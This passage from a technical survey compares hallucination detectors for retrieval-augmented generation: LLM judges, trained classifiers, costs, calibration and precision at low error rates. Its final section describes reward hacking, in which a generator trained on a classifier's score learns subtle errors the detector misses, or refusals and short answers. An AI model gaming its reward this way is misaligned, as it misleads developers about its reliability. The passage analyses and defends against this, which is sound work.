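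Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, GPT-6 Sol, on nearly all of RAGTruth's test answers. They also tested decision models, which output probabilities instead of prose. The table compares two of their results with earlier ones. The figures are percentages for whole answers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean answers that a detector flagged.

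| Detector | Kind | Hallucinated answers caught | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Judge | 98 | 59 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Judge | 94 | 29 | 76 |
| Perplexity's decision model | Decision model | 69 | 3 | 79 |
| Llama-2-13B | Trained on RAGTruth | 81 | 13 | 79 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Trained on RAGTruth | 78 | 10 | 79 |
| SOPO | Trained on RAGTruth | 82 | 6 | 85 |

The best trained classifier's lead over the judge has shrunk from 15 points to 9. The test may also understate what current judges can do. Liu, Xue and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, and the cost they report implies fewer than 100 tokens of output per answer, too few for much reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test of judging answers, rose from 84.4% to 93.4% when it could reason first, at about twice the price. The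 gain on RAGTruth could be smaller, because checking an answer against a short passage may need less reasoning.

Language models used as judges were already more accurate than trained detectors in 2025 when tested on data from several sources. Across four sets of summaries, Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o with its best prompt averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the trained detector MiniCheck 7B and 65.8% for Vectara's much smaller HHEM-2.1-Open.

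### Better detection or better knowledge of the rules?

A classifier trained on RAGTruth learns from thousands of its annotators' decisions, whereas a language model used as a judge is given only a prompt. Part of the classifier's lead may therefore come from learning what those annotators marked. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score always depends on both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark determines the kinds of error, the labelling rule and the metric.

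A question that describes the task better can raise a model's score substantially, with no change to the model. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, on RAGTruth. Jev's AUC rose from 0.79 with a generic question to 0.88 with one about faithfulness to the source.

Knowing the annotators' habits matters even more when the task is to mark exact words. For Mu-SHROOM answers labelled by several people, Belikova and Rykov scored each person's spans against the majority of the others. The average character-level F1 was only 0.65, even though everyone had the same task and instructions. Unlike a judge, a trained classifier can learn where a dataset's annotators usually begin and end a span. The gap in span-level F1 on RAGTruth between GPT-4-turbo (28%) and LettuceDetect-large (59%) therefore exaggerates the difference in their ability to find errors.

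Counting the errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed could even reverse the ranking for whole answers. GPT-6 Sol flagged about 500 of the 1,732 answers labelled clean. Yu and colleagues' reviewers later found errors in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none, apparently from the same set of 2,675. If the 500 overlapped with the 676 only as much as chance would predict, GPT-6 Sol's F1 on the corrected labels would be about 72%. If all 500 were among the 676, it would be about 92%. LettuceDetect's F1 on those labels is 68%. However, a language model helped to choose which labels the reviewers checked, so the corrections probably favour language-model judges.

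Learning the label rules is still useful when those rules are the operator's own. A classifier can learn them from local labels, and a language model judge can often learn them from a clear instruction. To compare the two fairly, the operator should give the judge the full labelling guide and test both on new answers labelled under that guide.

### Speed and running cost

Small trained classifiers are fast. Kovács and Recski report that LettuceDetect, with at most 396 million weights, checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor, so a million answers would take about five to nine hours. The first row of the table assumes that the processor costs $2 an hour. The other rows use the times and prices that Liu, Xue and colleagues recorded on RAGTruth.

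| Detector | Seconds per answer | Cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.02–0.03 | $9–19 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 0.34 | $34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0 | $4,100 |

These running costs don't include labelling. At the $2.50 per answer assumed earlier, human labels for a corpus as large as RAGTruth cost about $44,500, which would pay for GPT-6 Sol to judge nearly 11 million answers. A company that adds 500 of its own labels to public data spends $1,250, enough for about 300,000 judgements. If it has fewer answers than that to check, GPT-6 Sol is cheaper, even before counting engineers' time.

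Decision models further weaken the cost argument. Perplexity's decision model matches GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy of 82.7% on RAGTruth at under 1% of the price. A classifier that saves $15 to $25 per million answers compared with Perplexity's model would never recoup the cost of a large labelling project. Cost alone is therefore a good reason to use an existing classifier, but it rarely justifies building one.

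Speed is a better reason to use a classifier. A chatbot feels slower if it waits two seconds for a verdict, while a classifier adds almost no delay. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, describes a detector called HaluGate that scores each token and then applies an NLI model. HaluGate takes 76 to 162 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with the project's estimate of 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-4 as a judge.

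A fixed classifier also keeps giving the same verdict on the same answer. *HHEM 2.1*, an article on Vectara's site, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used as judges on RAGTruth, had nearly the opposite balance of precision and recall from the one Niu and colleagues had published. The company, which sells a competing product, suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between. It offers no direct test of this explanation, but an operator who relies on a hosted judge should retest it after every update.

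### HHEM and Lynx in use

Vectara launched HHEM in late 2023 and includes it in its own RAG service. Every query returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the answer is consistent with the retrieved text and a low score suggests hallucination. In Vectara's example, a source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary adds the names of a director and two writers. The first open version of HHEM gave this summary 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

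HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version, has 110 million weights. Vectara reports that it checks a text of about 2,000 tokens in less than 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor. The full HHEM-2.1 takes 0.6 seconds for 4,096 tokens on a consumer graphics card, while a method that splits the answer into claims and checks each with GPT-4 can take 35 seconds. In Vectara's tests on news summaries and two parts of RAGTruth, HHEM-2.1 had a higher F1 than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, but it did not always beat the slower claim-by-claim method.

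HHEM does worse in outside tests. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on RAGTruth and got an AUC of 0.655. Their own detector, a simple classifier that uses measures such as the share of the answer's words missing from the source, reached 0.798 and took 6 milliseconds to HHEM's 223. But they cut HHEM's input at 512 tokens, and RAGTruth's examples average about 800, so in many cases HHEM can't have received all the evidence. Their detector's AUC was also lower within each task, between 0.66 and 0.77, because a detector can raise its pooled AUC by recognising business overviews.

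Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that many leading models had rates below 5% on this leaderboard by December 2024. At such low rates the detector's own mistakes matter a great deal. If a generator hallucinates in a share h of its summaries, and the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the leaderboard will show:

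reported rate = c × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose the reported hallucination rate is 5% and the detector catches 60% of hallucinated summaries. The true rate is 5.2% if the detector's false-alarm rate is 2%, but only 1.8% if the false-alarm rate is 4%. The ranking of two good models can therefore depend on whose style causes more false alarms. Tamber and colleagues, several of them at Vectara, built a second leaderboard in which a language model is given human-labelled examples when it judges each summary.

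Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a much larger classifier, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned on hallucination datasets. It takes the question, the source and the answer together as input. In tests by Emery and colleagues, Lynx caught 92% of hallucinated examples with a precision of 75%, and HHEM-2.1-Open caught 84% with a precision of 72%. Half the test examples were hallucinated, so both would have far lower precision in most real systems, where hallucinations are rarer. Ragas Faithfulness, which prompts a general language model to check each claim, was slightly less accurate overall than Lynx, at 79% against 81%.

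When Emery and colleagues left out summaries, Lynx fell from third place to fifth among the seven detectors. Many of the remaining examples had no question, so Lynx received "None" as the question, which may have hurt its performance. Lynx also returned only a yes-or-no verdict in this comparison, so an operator couldn't trade recall for precision by moving a threshold, as they can with HHEM's score.

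### When errors are rare

Precision falls as hallucinations become rarer, and a formula shows how fast. If π is the share of answers that are hallucinated, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, about the figures for Niu and colleagues' classifier, give these results:

| Share of answers hallucinated | Precision |
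|---|---|
| 35% | 77% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 6% |

The first row matches RAGTruth's test set, and current systems are closer to the other two rows. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) counted wrong answers from commercial RAG systems on questions that their documents could answer. CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers out of 3,000 and Google's Gemini gave 70, or about 2% each. The share of answers that are unfaithful to the documents could differ from this share of factually wrong ones.

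The next table shows what would happen if 64 of 3,000 answers were hallucinated and each detector kept its catch rate and false-alarm rate from RAGTruth.

| Detector | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 60 | 846 | 7% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 50 | 299 | 14% |
| SOPO | 52 | 175 | 23% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 44 | 94 | 32% |

GPT-6 Sol had an F1 only three points below LettuceDetect's on RAGTruth, but here it raises nearly three times as many false alarms. Some of these would be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, so its true precision is probably higher. An operator with a good generator should still choose a detector mainly by its false-alarm rate. The rate needed for a wanted precision P is:

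f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

If 2% of answers are hallucinated, a classifier with 80% recall can wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of the clean answers if at least half of its flags are to be correct. None of the detectors in the table reaches that precision at its published threshold.

An operator can remove many false alarms by running the classifier on every answer and sending only the flagged ones to a strong judge. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, the classifier would flag about 430 of the 3,000 answers. If GPT-6 Sol were the judge and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, 48 correct flags and 110 false ones would remain, a precision of 30%. The judge would cost about a seventh as much as it would for all the answers.

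In practice, the mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on 4% of RAGTruth's answers, about three times the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

Other systems use the first detector's confidence to decide which answers to pass on. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a method that accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Liu, Xue and colleagues instead had the most accurate decision model judge first, then passed its least confident cases to the next most accurate one. On RAGTruth, this reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, 1.9 points above GPT-6 Sol, at a few percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose how many answers to pass on using the same data they evaluated on, but choosing on separate data lowered the results by at most half a point. A vote among three decision models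 did worse on RAGTruth than the best one alone, because two weak models could outvote it.

*RAGScope* instead divides answers by how risky its detector rates them. The riskiest 10% of RAGTruth's answers went to review, and 75% of those were hallucinated. The system would accept the safest half without further checks, but 14% of those were hallucinated too. That is about 190 unfaithful answers among 1,350, which is too many for a medical service but possibly acceptable for restaurant descriptions.

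### Calibration and the choice of threshold

An operator needs calibrated scores to decide which answers are uncertain enough to pass on. A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are hallucinated, and likewise for every other score. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If a calibrated classifier's scores were all halved, its AUC would stay the same, but about 80% of the answers scored at 0.4 would be hallucinated.

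A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 60 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.90 and 80% of them are correct, while another 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 65% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

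In tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues covering five types of error, four of the decision models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.08 and 0.14. GPT-6 Sol, which had to state its own probability, had an average of 0.16. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A person who reviewed only its uncertain verdicts would therefore miss most of its mistakes.

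Developers can repair poor calibration with a few labelled answers. Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b, to the classifier's raw output z:

p = σ(az + b)

Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can correct more complicated distortions but needs more data. Goswami and Kurra used Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for summaries and dialogue. They report an ECE of about 0.01 on all three, but only on the examples they used to fit the curves.

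When scores are calibrated, the expected precision of a set of flags is their average score. Suppose an operator wants 80% precision and has five answers with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Flagging the first four gives an average of 0.84, and adding the fifth lowers it to 0.79. The threshold should therefore lie between 0.60 and 0.70, well below 0.80.

The operator should then check the result on real answers. Measuring precision takes little labelling because people need to label only the flagged answers. If 40 of 50 flags are correct, the true precision is probably between 67% and 89%. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed errors are scattered among the unflagged answers. If 13 errors remain among about 2,570 unflagged answers, a random sample of 200 would contain about one of them.

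On a new subject, a detector's ranking of answers can fail as well as its threshold. *RAGScope* describes a classifier trained on five of the six datasets in HaluBench, a test set released with Lynx, and tested on the sixth. Its average AUC was 0.47, worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 when all six were also in the training data. Counting the words in the answer that don't appear in the source text gave 0.64. Retraining only on labels from the new dataset raised the classifier's AUC to 0.67 with 50 labels and 0.69 with 200. This classifier used only a few word-based measures, and a large encoder may transfer better, but the result is a reason not to reuse a calibrated detector on a new subject without fresh labels.

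### Choosing and repairing answers

A classifier can also help an operator pick the better of two drafts. Niu and colleagues tested this on 450 inputs in the experiment with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B described earlier. Keeping the answer with fewer marked spans for each input cut the share of hallucinated answers from 52.4% to 41.1%. Keeping only answers with no marked spans cut it to 19.3%, but then only 328 inputs got an answer.

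Both rules delivered about 265 faithful answers, but the first also delivered about 185 hallucinated ones, and the strict rule only 63. The classifier left 122 inputs unanswered under the strict rule, and nearly all of them would therefore have had a hallucinated answer otherwise. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strict rule left only two inputs unanswered and cut the share of hallucinated answers from 9.8% to 4.8%.

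Niu and colleagues suggest generating more drafts so that every input gets an unflagged answer. This would not make the accepted answers more reliable, because the extra drafts come from the same mix of faithful and hallucinated answers. If 52% of drafts are hallucinated, and the classifier misses 20% of those and accepts 87% of the faithful ones, then about 20% of unflagged drafts are hallucinated, close to the measured 19.3%. On difficult inputs, where nearly every draft is wrong, the first one to pass is likely to contain an error that the classifier can't detect.

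A detector can also help correct the text it flags. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines a detector trained on RAGTruth with a step that verifies the detector's findings and another that rewrites the answer. Language models from three families serve as judges. Separate judges are important because a rewrite that merely hides the error from the detector would otherwise count as a repair.

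### The score as a training reward

The same problem becomes more serious when the classifier's score helps train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, the classifier scores them, and training makes the unflagged answers more likely, whether or not they are faithful.

Suppose that a generator gives three kinds of answer, and that the reward is 1 for an unflagged answer and 0 for a flagged one. The figures are invented:

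| Kind of answer | Share before training | Flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 65% | 13% | 0.87 |
| Evident error | 30% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Subtle error of a kind the classifier misses | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |

The subtle errors earn more than the faithful answers, because the classifier sometimes flags faithful answers by mistake. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. If training can only shift probability between the three kinds, each ends up with a share proportional to:

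original share × e^(reward / β)

| Training | Answers flagged | Answers truly hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 35% |
| Mild (β = 0.1) | 12% | 15% |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 7% | 81% |

Mild training helps because it removes obvious errors. Strong training replaces faithful answers with subtle errors, but the share of flagged answers keeps falling, so a developer who watched only the classifier's score would think the model was still improving.

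The generator could also learn to refuse more often or give shorter answers. In their prompt for judging faithfulness, Liu, Xue and colleagues instruct the judge to accept answers in which the chatbot declines or can't help. That is correct for measuring hallucinations, but as a reward it would give full marks to a chatbot that refused every question. A classifier that has learned to associate length with errors would also reward short answers.

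*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) uses such a reward in a system that answers questions about satellite and aerial images. A detector lists the types of hallucination in each response. A response with none gets 1, and the reward falls as hallucinations become more numerous or severe. If the detector returns no diagnosis, the response gets 0.5. Assuming that its severity score can't exceed 1, a response with a detected factual error gets at most 0.5, so a response that made the detector fail would do at least as well.

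None of these studies measured a generator learning to exploit a hallucination classifier, so the size of the risk is uncertain. A developer can limit it by stopping training early, rewarding helpful answers as well as unflagged ones, and retraining the classifier on errors it has missed. People have to find those errors by regularly labelling fresh samples of the generator's answers, including unflagged ones. If the share of hallucinated answers in these samples stops falling while the classifier's scores for the answers keep improving, further training is teaching the generator to avoid flags.
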